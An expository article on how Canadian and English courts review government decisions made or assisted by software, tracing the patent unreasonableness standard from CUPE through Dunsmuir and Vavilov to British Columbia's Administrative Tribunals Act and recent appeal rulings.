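# Judicial review of automated government decisions: patent unreasonableness and the alternatives

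## How courts review public decisions, and what software changes

Judicial review is a court's check that a public decision was lawful. The decision may be a visa refusal, a town by-law, a tribunal's ruling or a benefits agency's letter stopping a payment. Lawyers call these administrative decisions. They make up most of the legal decisions that affect people, according to *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff. The people who make them are often neither judges nor lawyers. Some now use software that calculates an entitlement, scores an applicant for risk or drafts the decision letter.

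Courts often defer to these officials, letting a decision stand even when the judges might have decided otherwise. The most deferential Canadian test is patent unreasonableness, under which a court sets aside a decision only if its defect is obvious and severe. Judges developed this restraint for decisions that people made and could explain. Software now contributes some outputs that nobody can fully explain, and a judge who reads the file may not be able to see what went wrong.

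### Review, appeal and fair procedure

A reviewing court checks whether a decision was lawful rather than deciding the case afresh. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), compares the court to a referee because it intervenes when a public authority breaks a rule, not when it dislikes the result. In English law, the authority must have the power to make the decision, avoid binding its discretion or handing it to someone else, follow a fair procedure, consider everything relevant and nothing else, and reach a reasonable or proportionate result. When a Canadian court finds a decision unreasonable, it normally sends the matter back to the official, who may reach the same result again on better grounds.

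An appeal exists only where the legislature has created one, and it usually gives judges a larger role than judicial review does. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), now the leading Canadian case on judicial review, the majority held that a court hearing such an appeal should apply the standards it would apply to a lower court's judgment. The judges decide questions of law for themselves but leave findings of fact alone unless they find a "palpable and overriding error", meaning one that is obvious and affects the outcome. A person whose benefit has stopped may therefore get a fresh answer on a point of law or only a deferential check, depending on whether the statute includes a right of appeal.

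A person seeking judicial review can challenge the substance of a decision by arguing that the agency misread the law or had no evidence for its finding. She can also challenge the fairness of the procedure, for example because the agency never disclosed the case against her or never let her answer it. How much procedure the law requires depends on the setting. The Supreme Court of Canada lists five factors, including the importance of the decision to the person and the procedure the agency itself chose. The Court does not require written reasons for every decision, but officials tend to owe them where the person had a right to take part, where a refusal would affect her severely, or where she can appeal.

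Complaints about software can concern procedure ("nobody told me that a score existed") or substance ("the score is wrong"). A person who never learns about the score can make neither complaint.

### The record and the burden of proof

The reviewing court works from the record, the material before the decision-maker that the court may look at. Canadian judges read an official's reasons together with the evidence, the parties' submissions, public policies and guidelines, and the agency's past decisions. But the Supreme Court of Canada calls it unacceptable for an agency to give someone inadequate reasons and then defend the decision with internal records that person could not see.

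On judicial review, courts mostly exclude new evidence, but the Federal Court of Appeal recognises narrow exceptions. One lets a challenger file an affidavit to show that the record contains no evidence at all on a key finding, but not to add evidence on a point the decision-maker had already dealt with.

These rules suit a paper file. When a model has contributed to a decision, the file may contain only a score or a coloured flag, or no trace of the model. A vendor may hold the model's training data and error rates, and the official who made the decision may never have seen them. A challenger trying to prove the model unreliable will probably need material from outside the record, which the ordinary rule makes hard to introduce.

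The challenger also bears the burden of proving that the decision is unreasonable. The majority in *Vavilov* wrote that a "minor misstep" in the reasoning is not enough, and that the flaw must be "sufficiently central or significant" (extracts on file with Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, 2021). The challenger can usually look for that flaw in the reasons for a human decision, but if the decision was automated, she may have to find it in a system that she has no right to inspect.

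### From correctness to strong deference

A standard of review determines how closely a court examines a decision when considering whether to set it aside. Under correctness, the judges answer the question themselves, without deference. Under reasonableness, the usual Canadian standard, they ask whether the official's reasons justify the decision. Patent unreasonableness is the most deferential standard and survives mainly because British Columbia's legislature wrote it into statute. Legislatures may choose the standard, within the limits of the rule of law. British Columbia's legislature has also told courts to apply correctness when they review how the province's human rights tribunal interprets statutes.

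Canadian judges have repeatedly revised this scale. Fluker (2020) described the Supreme Court before *Vavilov* as standing at "yet another fork in the road". In *Vavilov* (2025), an address on the case's first five years, Federal Court of Appeal judge Stratas reports that the new scheme has lasted and that lower courts apply it without complaint. He also accuses the Supreme Court of sometimes practising "disguised correctness review", in which judges claim to defer but decide the question themselves. If he is right, the standard a court names does not always show how closely it will examine a decision.

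Judges have justified deference on the grounds that officials know their field, are closer to the people concerned, and work faster and more cheaply than courts. The majority in *Vavilov* gave a simpler reason, which is that the legislature gave the decision to an official rather than a court, and judges should respect that choice. Expertise still matters when a court reads the official's reasons, because a result that puzzles a judge may make sense to someone who knows how the scheme works in practice.

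Software makes both of these grounds harder to rely on. The legislature gave the power to an official, and it is not obvious that courts owe a vendor's model the same respect. The majority told judges to look for expertise that the official has demonstrated in the reasons. A puzzling output from a model may reflect a real pattern in the data or a mistake, and a judge has little basis for telling which if nobody can give reasons for it.

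### Three kinds of automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or shapes a public decision. The oldest kind follows fixed rules. A programmer writes "if this, then that" instructions and controls every one of them. Williams points out that even a hand-drawn decision tree counts as an algorithm. Her examples include the ICA1, a form that English prisons have used to sort prisoners into categories. Such a system can be complicated, but someone who knows the law can in principle find the line where the program departs from the statute.

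Designers train a predictive model on past cases instead of writing its rules in this way, and it then gives a new case a score or a class. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), give the example of a model that estimates how likely a person is to commit further offences if released on bail. The errors of such models are measured as rates across many cases. Williams illustrates this with an imaginary system that picks out drawings of suns from among lightning bolts. Shown 14 suns and 9 bolts, it labels seven drawings as suns and is right about four. It has found 4 of the 14 suns and correctly rejected 6 of the 9 bolts, so its overall accuracy is 10 out of 23. Which figure matters depends on the use. Missed cases are the worse error in a cancer test, while false accusations may be worse in a fraud investigation. None of these figures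 can be seen from a single result, and a person who is wrongly flagged gets the same output as someone who is correctly flagged.

An official handling a housing application might use a language model, which generates text, to draft a refusal letter from the file. The letter can read like a careful official's reasons whether or not it reflects how anyone reached the decision, so a court may have plenty of reasoning to read and still be misled.

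Any of these systems may make a decision alone or advise an official who then signs it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi wrote in 2023 that agencies were mostly using machine learning to advise. The difference matters in European data protection law. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, Williams explains, people have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless there is a legal basis for it. A public authority will usually need legislation to provide that basis.

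Whether an official signs the decision affects whose reasoning the court examines on judicial review. If an official signs, the judges read that official's reasons, and the model's recommendation may be one item among many in the record or may not appear at all. An official who always follows the recommendation has arguably given up the discretion the law requires her to exercise, and English courts treat giving up that discretion as a ground for intervening. But to prove this, a challenger would need to know how often officials depart from the recommendation, and the challenger's own file will not contain that number.

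### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when officials, courts or the people it affects cannot tell why it gave its output. The cause can be secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, or complexity that even experts cannot understand. Court orders work better against some of these causes than others.

In *Bridges*, an English case from 2020, South Wales Police had scanned faces in public places with a vendor's live facial recognition software. The vendor's witness said that the training data held roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but withheld the details as commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal understood the commercial concern but held that, without the details, the force could not fulfil its own legal duty to consider discrimination.

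A court can solve much of this problem by ordering disclosure, under confidentiality terms if necessary. Williams would prefer a regulator that inspects the data privately and certifies the system. But a disclosure order can only produce information that somebody has kept. The police did not know what data had trained the system, so an order against them alone would not have revealed this. They had also deleted the data of everyone who passed the cameras without triggering an alert, which protected privacy but removed the data that, in the court's view, a proper check for bias required.

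The same case shows how a lack of technical knowledge can affect a review of software. A police officer reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and reported no sign of bias by sex or ethnicity. Yet 82 per cent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 per cent of those for men. The officer said in evidence that a number of the false alerts for women involved two people with unusually generic faces, which might explain the difference. A statistician would need to judge whether that explanation is good enough, and the Court of Appeal noted that the officer was not a technical expert.

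Disclosure alone does not help someone who cannot interpret the material. Expert evidence can help if the court admits it despite the usual limits on the record, but judges may then have to choose between experts. In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal said that choosing between experts was not its role, but according to Williams it then did something very similar. She doubts that the court could have given the police useful guidance without doing so.

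Automated decisions are hardest to review when the model is too complex to explain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi describe models that draw on more data than a person could read in a lifetime and combine them through so many interconnected steps that even experienced engineers, including the designers, often cannot explain a particular result. They borrow the example of an algorithm that predicts someone's taste in shoes from the fruit she buys for breakfast. The prediction may be accurate even though nobody can explain it. A judge could order the agency to disclose every number in such a model and still not learn the reason for a result, because the agency has no explanation to disclose.

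Courts can still review some complex models. Sarid and Ben-Zvi exclude three kinds of system from their concern: those whose outputs a person can check independently, such as a face match that an officer compares with the photograph; those that give some usable account of how they reached a prediction; and those whose design and likely biases someone can explain. A court might also order tests of a model's error rates, which would reveal a good deal about its reliability but not why it scored one applicant as it did. Review is hardest for predictions about the future, like the bail score, because if the court refuses bail over a high score, nobody will ever find out whether that person would have offended.

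A person who challenges an opaque automated decision under a deferential standard must show a serious flaw to judges who will not decide the matter themselves. The challenger must rely largely on the record, which may not contain evidence of the flaw. The more deferential the standard, the more obvious the flaw must be, and an opaque system may not reveal one.

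## The patent unreasonableness test and where it still applies

The patent unreasonableness test came out of a strike at the New Brunswick Liquor Corporation, during which managers did the strikers' jobs. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) complained to the provincial labour board. Under the Public Service Labour Relations Act, an employer could not "replace the striking employees or fill their position with any other employee". The Act's definition of "employee" excluded managers, so the corporation argued that they could lawfully do the strikers' work. The union replied that the words "with any other employee" limited only the ban on filling a position permanently, and that nobody could replace a striker temporarily.

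The board agreed with the union. It also upheld the corporation's complaint that strikers had picketed, which the same subsection forbade. The board thought the legislature had banned both strikebreaking and picketing to reduce the risk of violence. New Brunswick's Court of Appeal read the subsection differently and overturned the decision. In *CUPE v. New Brunswick Liquor Corporation* (1979), a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada restored it. Justice Dickson called the subsection "very badly drafted" and accepted that it could have several meanings, including the board's. He wrote that a court should intervene only if the board's reading was so patently unreasonable that it "cannot be rationally supported by the relevant legislation".

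One reason for this restraint was section 101 of the Act, which made the board's decisions final and barred courts from questioning them. Such a provision, called a privative clause, protects what a tribunal does within its powers, or jurisdiction, so a judge who disagreed with a tribunal could label its mistake "jurisdictional" and review it anyway. *Judicial Review*, a case comment on the decision, describes this habit and reports a scholar's worry that in England every legal error might soon count as jurisdictional. Dickson told judges not to be quick to apply the label in doubtful cases. He also gave the board's expertise as a reason for restraint, since the legislature had chosen a specialised body to settle labour disputes.

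Dickson asked whether the statute could rationally support the board's interpretation of it. He did not require the error to be immediately obvious. The Court added that requirement later, when it introduced another deferential standard and had to distinguish the two.

### Obvious defects and severe defects

In *Southam* (1997), a competition case, the Supreme Court created an intermediate standard called reasonableness simpliciter (plain reasonableness). Justice Iacobucci wrote that it differed from patent unreasonableness in "the immediacy or obviousness of the defect". A decision was patently unreasonable if the defect appeared on the face of the tribunal's reasons. If finding the defect took "some significant searching or testing", the decision was unreasonable but would survive the more deferential patent unreasonableness test. Alexi's *What is the standard of review*, a page from a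 legal research company, quotes an Alberta judge who applied this passage to a labour arbitration in 2001. The judge thought the arbitrator's decisions were wrong but felt "uneasy" about calling them patently unreasonable.

Iacobucci added that a judge may still look at the record, and in a difficult case may have to do a great deal of reading and thinking to understand the problem. But once the judge understands it, a patently unreasonable decision should be evident.

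In *Ryan* (2003), the Court returned to the definition of patent unreasonableness. A discipline committee had disbarred a New Brunswick lawyer for misconduct that everyone admitted was egregious. Harper Grey's *The Law Society of New Brunswick succeeded on its appeal* reports that the province's Court of Appeal had interfered with the penalty and the Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court was applying the intermediate standard and described patent unreasonableness only for contrast, but judges still quote the description. Iacobucci wrote, in a passage that Alexi reproduces, that a patently unreasonable defect, "once identified, can be explained simply and easily". He described a patently unreasonable decision as "clearly irrational", or so flawed that no amount of deference can justify letting it stand.

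The last phrase adds that the error must be severe as well as obvious, and an error can be one without the other. A tribunal might make an arithmetic error that anyone can see but that changes a payment by only a dollar. Another might rely on a table with swapped columns and so refuse everyone who qualifies. That error is severe, but nobody would notice it without checking the table.

Whether expert evidence about a model could help a challenger depends on how a court reads these passages. Suppose a tribunal relied on a risk score, and a statistician can show that the model does no better than chance for one group of applicants. On a strict reading of *Southam*, the statistician's work is itself "searching or testing", so the need for it shows that the defect is not patent. Iacobucci's qualification leaves more room, since an expert could explain error rates to the judge, who might then see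 for herself that the tribunal had misread one. *Ryan* leaves still more room, because "once identified" suggests that a defect is patent if someone can easily explain it, however hard it was to find, as with the swapped columns.

Neither case involved software, and a court could reasonably prefer the strict reading. The challenger would also need the expert's evidence in the record, which usually means presenting it to the tribunal first.

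British Columbia judges have since described patent unreasonableness in other ways. In *Halvarson*, a 2021 ruling that Alexi summarises, patently unreasonable decisions include those "bordering on the absurd" and those based on no evidence, as opposed to insufficient evidence. A finding can therefore survive review on weak evidence, and a tribunal might treat a model's score as some evidence.

### Why the Supreme Court abolished it

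Judges complained about the three standards for years. *Substantive Review*, a set of teaching materials from Open Casebook, collects some of their complaints. In 1997 Justice Barry of Newfoundland compared the standards to three transparent objects in the hands of a juggler, and wondered whether there were really three. Justice Reed of the Federal Court wrote in 2000 that it was hard to see how anyone could call a decision unreasonable if its unreasonableness was not clear or obvious. In 2003 Justice LeBel of the Supreme Court expressed the same doubt more carefully. Both deferential standards began from the idea that an ambiguous statute can have more than one acceptable meaning, and LeBel thought that in practice courts would catch much the same errors with either.

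In *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick* (2008), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada merged patent unreasonableness and reasonableness simpliciter into a single reasonableness standard, leaving correctness as the only other standard. The province's Department of Justice had dismissed David Dunsmuir with four months' pay and without alleging misconduct. An adjudicator decided that the statute let him look into the reasons for the dismissal, found that the department had treated Dunsmuir unfairly, and ordered it to take him back. The Supreme Court found the adjudicator's reading of the statute unreasonable and ruled against Dunsmuir.

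It gave two reasons for dropping patent unreasonableness. First, any real difference between the deferential standards seemed "illusory". Second, the test might force a court to accept an irrational decision because its irrationality was not clear enough, which was hard to reconcile with the rule of law.

These reasons are somewhat inconsistent, because the difference between the standards cannot be illusory if patent unreasonableness ever upholds a decision that plain reasonableness review would strike down. Perhaps the majority meant that most judges ignored the distinction and that the few who applied it strictly got bad results. The rule-of-law objection matters more for opaque software.

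Justice Binnie agreed with the outcome in *Dunsmuir* but partly defended the old test. He accepted that the attempts to define it had been "unproductive and distracting", but thought "patent" was "not a bad description of the hurdle" that a challenger had to clear. He thought calling the most deferential standard "reasonableness" might tempt judges to reweigh the evidence and substitute their own view of what was reasonable. He also expected arguments about degrees of deference to continue within the merged standard, and compared the majority to a traffic engineer who moves congestion from one intersection to the next.

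Binnie's worry is fair, and it applies to software too. A judge who dislikes algorithms might set aside a sound decision simply because a model contributed to it, and a demanding test makes that harder.

### Survival in British Columbia's statute

*Dunsmuir* changed judge-made common law but did not repeal any legislation. British Columbia's legislature had passed the *Administrative Tribunals Act* (BC Laws, 2004) four years earlier. Lawyers at Litigation Chambers (2018) explain that the Act narrowed the use of the intermediate standard and defined when a discretionary decision is patently unreasonable.

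The province's Court of Appeal settled in 2009 that the statutory test had survived. In a 2012 ruling quoted by Alexi, a trial judge wrote that the appeal decision "leaves no room for debate". The Supreme Court of Canada applied the test in *Fraser Health* in 2016. In a *Law Reform Proposal* from CBABC, the British Columbia branch of the Canadian Bar Association, administrative lawyers called the test an "anachronism". The legislature has nevertheless kept it, and sections 58 and 59 appear in the version of the Act current to February 2026.

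Which of the two sections applies depends on whether the tribunal has a privative clause.

| Question before the court | Section 58: privative clause | Section 59: no privative clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding of fact | Patent unreasonableness | Set aside if no evidence supports it or it is otherwise unreasonable |
| Question of law | Patent unreasonableness | Correctness |
| Exercise of discretion | Patent unreasonableness | Patent unreasonableness |
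| Common law procedural fairness | Whether the tribunal acted fairly | Whether the tribunal acted fairly |
| Other questions | Correctness | Correctness |

Under section 58, patent unreasonableness applies only to matters within the tribunal's exclusive jurisdiction. In *Kerton* (2011) the Court of Appeal used the wording of the privative clause to identify those matters. The judges noted that an older method, which weighed four factors including the tribunal's expertise, was circular because section 58 treats a tribunal as expert on any matter within its exclusive jurisdiction. The workers' compensation appeal tribunal had exclusive power over questions of "fact, law and discretion" arising in its work, so patent unreasonableness, the most deferential test, applied to its decision on extending an appeal deadline.

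Section 58 also requires a court to treat the tribunal as an expert on everything within its exclusive jurisdiction, whatever its members actually know. If a panel with no training in statistics accepts a model's output as reliable, a challenger can attack that finding but cannot ask for less deference because the panel did not understand the model.

For discretionary decisions, both sections define the test in the same way. A decision is patently unreasonable if the tribunal

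- exercises its discretion arbitrarily or in bad faith;
- exercises it for an improper purpose;
- relies entirely or predominantly on irrelevant factors; or
- fails to take statutory requirements into account.

The challenger must prove at least one of these four grounds, as the Court of Appeal held in a 2006 case that Alexi cites. None of the grounds mentions how easily a court can see the defect. On the wording alone, then, a challenger could win by proving that an irrelevant factor dominated a decision, even if the proof took a lot of work. But the Act requires that factor to have been at least the predominant one, so the challenger would have to show how much weight it carried, which may be the hardest thing to show with a predictive model.

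Findings of fact and law have no such definition, so judges rely on *Southam* and *Ryan*. A challenger may therefore do better by attacking the way a tribunal used its discretion than by attacking its finding that a score was accurate. The two are not always easy to distinguish, and courts have not kept the definitions entirely separate. In *Chao v. Hallmark Poultry Processors Ltd* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia quoted *Ryan* and said that it "aligns with" the statutory grounds.

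A tenancy dispute reported by Canadian Lawyer shows the kind of error that easily fails the test. An arbitrator had to decide whether "extenuating circumstances" excused a landlord for not moving into a property. The arbitrator instead repeatedly asked about "exceptional circumstances" and mixed in considerations from other parts of the tenancy legislation. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the decision was patently unreasonable. The mistake was clear from comparing the arbitrator's reasons with the statute.

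### The same words in Ontario

Section 45.8 of Ontario's Human Rights Code makes patent unreasonableness the standard for reviewing decisions of the province's human rights tribunal, but does not define it. Ontario courts have read the phrase to mean ordinary reasonableness. Double Aspect's *The Life and Times of Patent Unreasonableness* (2020), a post on a Canadian constitutional law blog, traces this reading to *Shaw v. Phipps*, where the Court of Appeal relied on *Dunsmuir*. The judges in the later *Intercounty Tennis Association* case also relied on the rule-of-law limit that *Vavilov* places on a legislature's choice of standard. They objected to letting an irrational decision stand merely because its irrationality was not obvious enough.

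Double Aspect shares that concern but rejects the solution. The legislature chose words that already had a meaning, and in the blog's view a court that reads them as ordinary reasonableness ignores that choice. It would rather courts address the constitutional question directly. Section 96 of the Constitution Act, 1867 protects the role of the superior courts in supervising officials, especially on questions of law. A standard that makes judges overlook errors because they are not obvious may intrude on that role and so be unconstitutional.

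According to the blog, no one was likely to take up this argument. The British Columbia appeal judges who applied the test in 2024 and 2026 rulings did not question its validity. But evidence that courts were upholding serious errors only because a model had obscured them would give a challenger a much better case for raising the argument.

### British Columbia rulings since Vavilov

*Vavilov* directed courts to begin with the official's reasons, but it is less clear whether British Columbia judges must do the same under their statute. The Supreme Court wrote in *Khosa* (2009) that general principles of administrative law would continue to shape what patent unreasonableness means, which left room for *Vavilov* to influence the test without replacing it.

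Trial judges disagreed almost at once about whether *Vavilov* affected the patent unreasonableness test. Slaw's *The ATA in the Age of Vavilov* (2020), a column in an online legal magazine, reviews the first rulings. In *College of New Caledonia*, the judge found nothing in *Vavilov* that changed the statutory test and used a definition from earlier cases. In *Guevara v. Louie*, the judge held that the Supreme Court's comments about reasons also applied under patent unreasonableness. The judge in *Metro Vancouver v. Belcarra South Preservation Society* also focused on the reasons.

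*Team Transport*, another 2020 case, falls in between. The judge began with the labour board's reasoning, as *Vavilov* directs, but felt bound to accept it unless it bordered on the absurd or was obviously untenable. Administrative Law Matters' *Patent Unreasonableness after Vavilov* (2021) similarly recommends reviewing decisions in the *Vavilov* manner while giving tribunals a wider margin. This seems the most workable reading. It respects the legislature's choice of a more deferential standard, and it has judges read the tribunal's reasoning, which they generally need to do to tell whether it is absurd.

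The disagreement matters most when a tribunal adopts a software output and explains little. If only the result counts, a court can uphold the decision so long as some evidence supports it, but if the reasons count as well, the court may set the decision aside because of a gap in them. British Columbia courts gave reasons some weight even before *Vavilov*. In *Samji*, a 2012 case that Alexi summarises, the judge held that reasons should let the court understand why the tribunal decided as it did, but that inadequate reasons were not enough on their own to defeat a decision.

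Recent appeal rulings have not settled the point. In 2024 the Court of Appeal considered a dispute over an inflatable hot tub on a 26th-floor patio, where the building's by-law allowed only plants, patio furniture and barbecues. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, whose statute also prescribes patent unreasonableness, decided that the tub was patio furniture because its owners could drain, deflate and move it. The trial judge found that the tribunal's decision was not patently unreasonable.

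Justice Saunders (2024), in *The Owners, Strata Plan BCS 3407 v. Emmerton*, disagreed, and the other two appeal judges concurred. The tribunal had looked only at whether the tub was movable and had ignored the purpose and context of the by-law. The tub held about 900 litres of water, which weighed nearly a tonne. The tribunal had also accepted that, if the tub burst, the water could run into drains in breach of municipal rules.

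Saunders examined the tribunal's reasoning closely without citing *Vavilov*. The judgment also draws on dictionary definitions, the weight of water, an engineer's report and a municipal bulletin, although a patently unreasonable decision is supposed to be obviously defective. A challenger could cite it to argue that a court may work through technical material before finding a decision patently unreasonable. But the tribunal already had the engineer's report and the bulletin, and the case depended on the meaning of two ordinary words. The judges may also simply have thought the tribunal was wrong. The trial judge and the appeal judges applied the same test to the same decision about a hot tub and reached opposite results, much as the test's early critics would have predicted.

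*Chao*, decided in March 2026, is more conventional. Ken Chao packed poultry for a company whose Covid-19 policy kept employees away from work if they lived with someone who had symptoms. He learned during a break that his roommate had tested positive, worked another 3.75 hours, and lost his job. He sought compensation for his six years of service. He did not say that a supervisor had told him to go back to work until the last stage before the Employment Standards Tribunal. The panel refused to admit this evidence because he could have given it earlier, and it also doubted that the evidence was true. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia held that the panel's decision was not patently unreasonable. The judges cited *Vavilov* for the rule that courts must respect a legislated standard, but did not discuss whether *Vavilov*'s approach to reasons applies.

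A party might also try to avoid the statutory test by arguing that a question matters to the whole legal system, since courts usually review such questions for correctness. The applicants in *Beach Place* (2020) made this argument about the meaning of "employment". According to Slaw, the trial judge agreed that the question was socially important but would not set aside the legislature's choice of standard. Someone who argues that tribunals' use of algorithms is a question for the whole legal system can expect the same answer.

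### Which decisions the statute covers

Under section 1.1, the Act's provisions apply to a tribunal or other body in British Columbia only if another enactment applies them to it. When the legislature passed the Act, it amended the statutes governing a range of tribunals, including those for employment standards, welfare benefits and workers' compensation. Most front-line officials are outside the scheme. In *Beach Place*, for example, the statutory standard applied to the Employment Standards Tribunal but not to the director whose decisions the tribunal hears on appeal.

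Clicklaw's *Review of Administrative Decisions for Public Complaints* also explains that people must normally use any internal review or appeal before they go to court. If an agency used software to refuse a benefit, the claimant would often have to challenge the refusal at a tribunal first, and a court would then review the tribunal's decision. If there were no tribunal, the court would generally review the official's decision for reasonableness under *Vavilov*.

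*Chao* shows how far the decision under review can be from the original one. An investigator interviewed the parties and wrote a report, which another official used to reject the claim. One tribunal panel dismissed Chao's appeal, and a second refused to reconsider it. The court could review only the second panel's decision, using the earlier ones as context. If software had written the investigator's report, the court would have had to decide whether the second panel's refusal to reopen the case, three steps later, was patently unreasonable.

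A tribunal's involvement can help the challenger. Where section 51 applies, the tribunal must give written reasons for its final decision, even if the agency's letter gave none. The Act also lets tribunals compel witnesses and order disclosure, where the legislature has extended that power to them. A claimant who suspects a faulty model should therefore ask for its error rates at the tribunal and present any expert evidence there.

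If she learns about the model only after the first decision, she must pass the Employment Standards Tribunal's test for new evidence, which Chao failed. The Tribunal admits new evidence only if it is relevant, material and credible, and the person could not have found and presented it earlier with reasonable diligence. If the agency had concealed the model from her, she would have a better excuse than Chao, who had forgotten to mention his supervisor.

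It is harder to find out whether the tribunal itself used software. Where section 55 applies, nobody can force a tribunal member to testify in a civil case about information obtained on the job, although a court can order the tribunal to produce its record. Section 61 also largely exempts members' personal notes and draft decisions from freedom of information requests. These protections are meant to let members deliberate in private but could also conceal a draft written by a language model.

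## Vavilov and review that starts from the reasons

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to a couple living in Canada under false names. He did not know that they worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service. He held a Canadian passport and believed he was Canadian. After his parents were arrested in the United States in 2010, he could not renew the passport. The government issued him a certificate of citizenship in 2013, but the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled it a year later. People born in Canada are generally citizens, but the law makes an exception for children of "a diplomatic or consular officer or other representative or employee" of a foreign government. The Registrar decided that this exception covered the children of spies.

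The Supreme Court of Canada held that her reading was unreasonable, because the exception could not reasonably extend to parents who had no diplomatic privileges and immunities. The majority also used the case to set out a general method for reviewing official decisions.

### Choosing the standard

Judges used to choose a standard of review by weighing the context of each decision, including how expert the official was. Under *Vavilov* they presume that reasonableness applies to every aspect of the decision. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Mason v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a deportation case, lists six exceptions:

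- the legislature has prescribed a standard, as British Columbia's has;
- the legislature has provided an appeal to a court;
- the case raises a constitutional question;
- the case raises a general question of law that is centrally important to the whole legal system;
- two administrative bodies' powers may overlap;
- a court and an administrative body can both be the first to decide the same legal question, an exception that the Court added in a 2022 copyright case.

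The exceptions are narrow. Daly, in *The Scope and Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* (2025), calls the ideas behind them "wafer thin" and struggles to think of many controversial uses of correctness since 2019. Earl Mason, one of the two men facing deportation in *Mason*, tried to widen the exceptions. The Federal Court had certified that his case raised a "serious question of general importance", and he argued that courts should review such questions for correctness. Justice Côté agreed, but the majority did not, because a question can matter greatly to the people it affects without affecting the legal system as a whole.

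A challenger therefore cannot get correctness review just because an agency used software. If she argues that a model violates her constitutional right to equality, the judges will decide for themselves what that right means. But a claim that her score was wrong disputes a finding of fact, and courts defer on those except in unusual circumstances. She would not be entitled to correctness review just because the government had written the model into a regulation, either. According to *2024 developments in administrative law relevant to energy law and regulation*, the Supreme Court held in *Auer* that courts should review regulations under the *Vavilov* framework too.

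### Reading the reasons first

A court reviewing a decision for reasonableness starts with the official's reasons. The judges read them with "respectful attention", try to follow the reasoning to its conclusion, and ask whether the reasoning has a serious flaw. They do not first work out their own answer and then compare the official's with it.

Both lower courts in *Mason* departed from this order. The Federal Court, which ruled before *Vavilov*, interpreted the statute itself and then compared the tribunal's reading with its own. The Federal Court of Appeal did a preliminary analysis of the statute to understand "the lay of the land" before turning to the reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected even this preliminary analysis, because judges who begin with their own view of the case may end up conducting correctness review.

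A defensible result is no longer enough for a decision to survive review. Daly (2021), in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Contemporary Administrative Law*, quotes a Federal Court judge who explained that judges used to begin with the outcome and look back at the reasons, but now begin with the reasons and ask whether they justify the outcome. The *Vavilov* majority added, in a passage reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, that an otherwise reasonable outcome cannot stand if the official reached it "on an improper basis". An agency therefore cannot defend a refusal merely by proving that its model is accurate. The model might predict well because it treats an applicant's neighbourhood as a sign of dishonesty, and a court could find that basis improper.

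Judges do not expect perfect reasons, and they may use the rest of the file to make sense of a short or clumsy passage. But they may not supply a justification that the official never gave. This limits what an agency can do once a case reaches court. Even if an expert hired by its lawyers correctly worked out which inputs produced a claimant's score, that analysis could not have been the official's reason for refusing the claim, because she did not have it at the time.

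### Two kinds of serious flaw

The majority described two kinds of flaw that make a decision unreasonable, though judges need not sort every error into one or the other.

The first is incoherent reasoning. A judge must be able to follow the official's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion without finding a fatal gap in the logic. The Supreme Court of Canada warned judges against a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error". It also wrote that reasons seldom help a court understand a decision if they only repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and state a result. A letter that software assembles from standard paragraphs can easily do no more than that.

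The second flaw is a result that the official has not justified in light of the law and the facts. The majority named seven things that limit what an official can reasonably decide: the statute that gives her the power, other relevant law, the principles for interpreting statutes, the evidence, the parties' arguments, the agency's past practice and the effect on the person concerned. How much each one matters varies. For example, a precisely worded statute leaves the official less room than a broadly worded one.

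The majority used *Baker*, a 1999 case about a request for a humanitarian exemption from deportation, to illustrate how evidence limits a decision-maker. The official had relied on irrelevant stereotypes and ignored relevant evidence. A predictive model, like a stereotype, draws conclusions about a person from the people she resembles. Whether a court would treat this as stereotyping probably depends on which characteristics the model used and whether they are relevant to the legal question.

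People can expect agencies to treat like cases alike, so an agency may depart from a longstanding practice only if it justifies the change. Software can make decisions more consistent because a fixed model will normally give two identical applications the same score. But when a vendor retrains the model, someone who would have qualified in March may fail in September. If nobody at the agency chose to change the practice, the agency may have no reasons for the change, and a court could find the later refusal unreasonable.

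### Answering arguments and reflecting the stakes

Officials must deal with the central arguments that people put to them, because reasons are the main way officials show that they have listened. They need not answer every point. The majority thought that requiring this would paralyse agencies.

When a decision would be especially harsh for someone, the official must also justify it more fully, explaining why it still best reflects what the legislature intended. The standard of review stays the same, according to another passage on caselaw.ninja, but a reason that is enough to refuse a parking permit may not be enough to deport someone.

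*Mason* shows how demanding these duties can be. Mason, a foreign national, fired a gun during an argument in a bar. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, but delay ended the case without a conviction. The government then tried to have him declared inadmissible to Canada on "security grounds", under a provision about violence that "would or might endanger the lives or safety" of people there. Mason argued that the provision covered only violence connected to national security. The Immigration Appeal Division, a tribunal, ruled against him.

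The tribunal read the provision alongside neighbouring ones, consulted a dictionary and discussed an earlier ruling that favoured Mason. The Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged all this but still found the decision unreasonable, mainly because the tribunal had not answered some of Mason's best arguments.

One of these arguments was that a foreign national with a criminal conviction could ask a minister for an exemption on humanitarian grounds, but Mason, who had no conviction, could not under the tribunal's reading. He would instead have to satisfy the minister that letting him stay was not contrary to the national interest. Mason also pointed out that when officials assess the risks of removing someone, they consider danger to the public in serious criminal cases but danger to "the security of Canada" in security cases. He warned that the tribunal's reading would cover bar fights and schoolyard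 fights, as well as young offenders whom Parliament had chosen to protect from removal for most crimes.

The Federal Court of Appeal was willing to assume that the tribunal had considered the points about exemptions and risk assessments "implicitly". It also read the tribunal's reasons as limiting the provision to violence that came close to threatening life. The Supreme Court found no basis for either conclusion and held that the Court of Appeal had supplied its own justification for the tribunal's decision.

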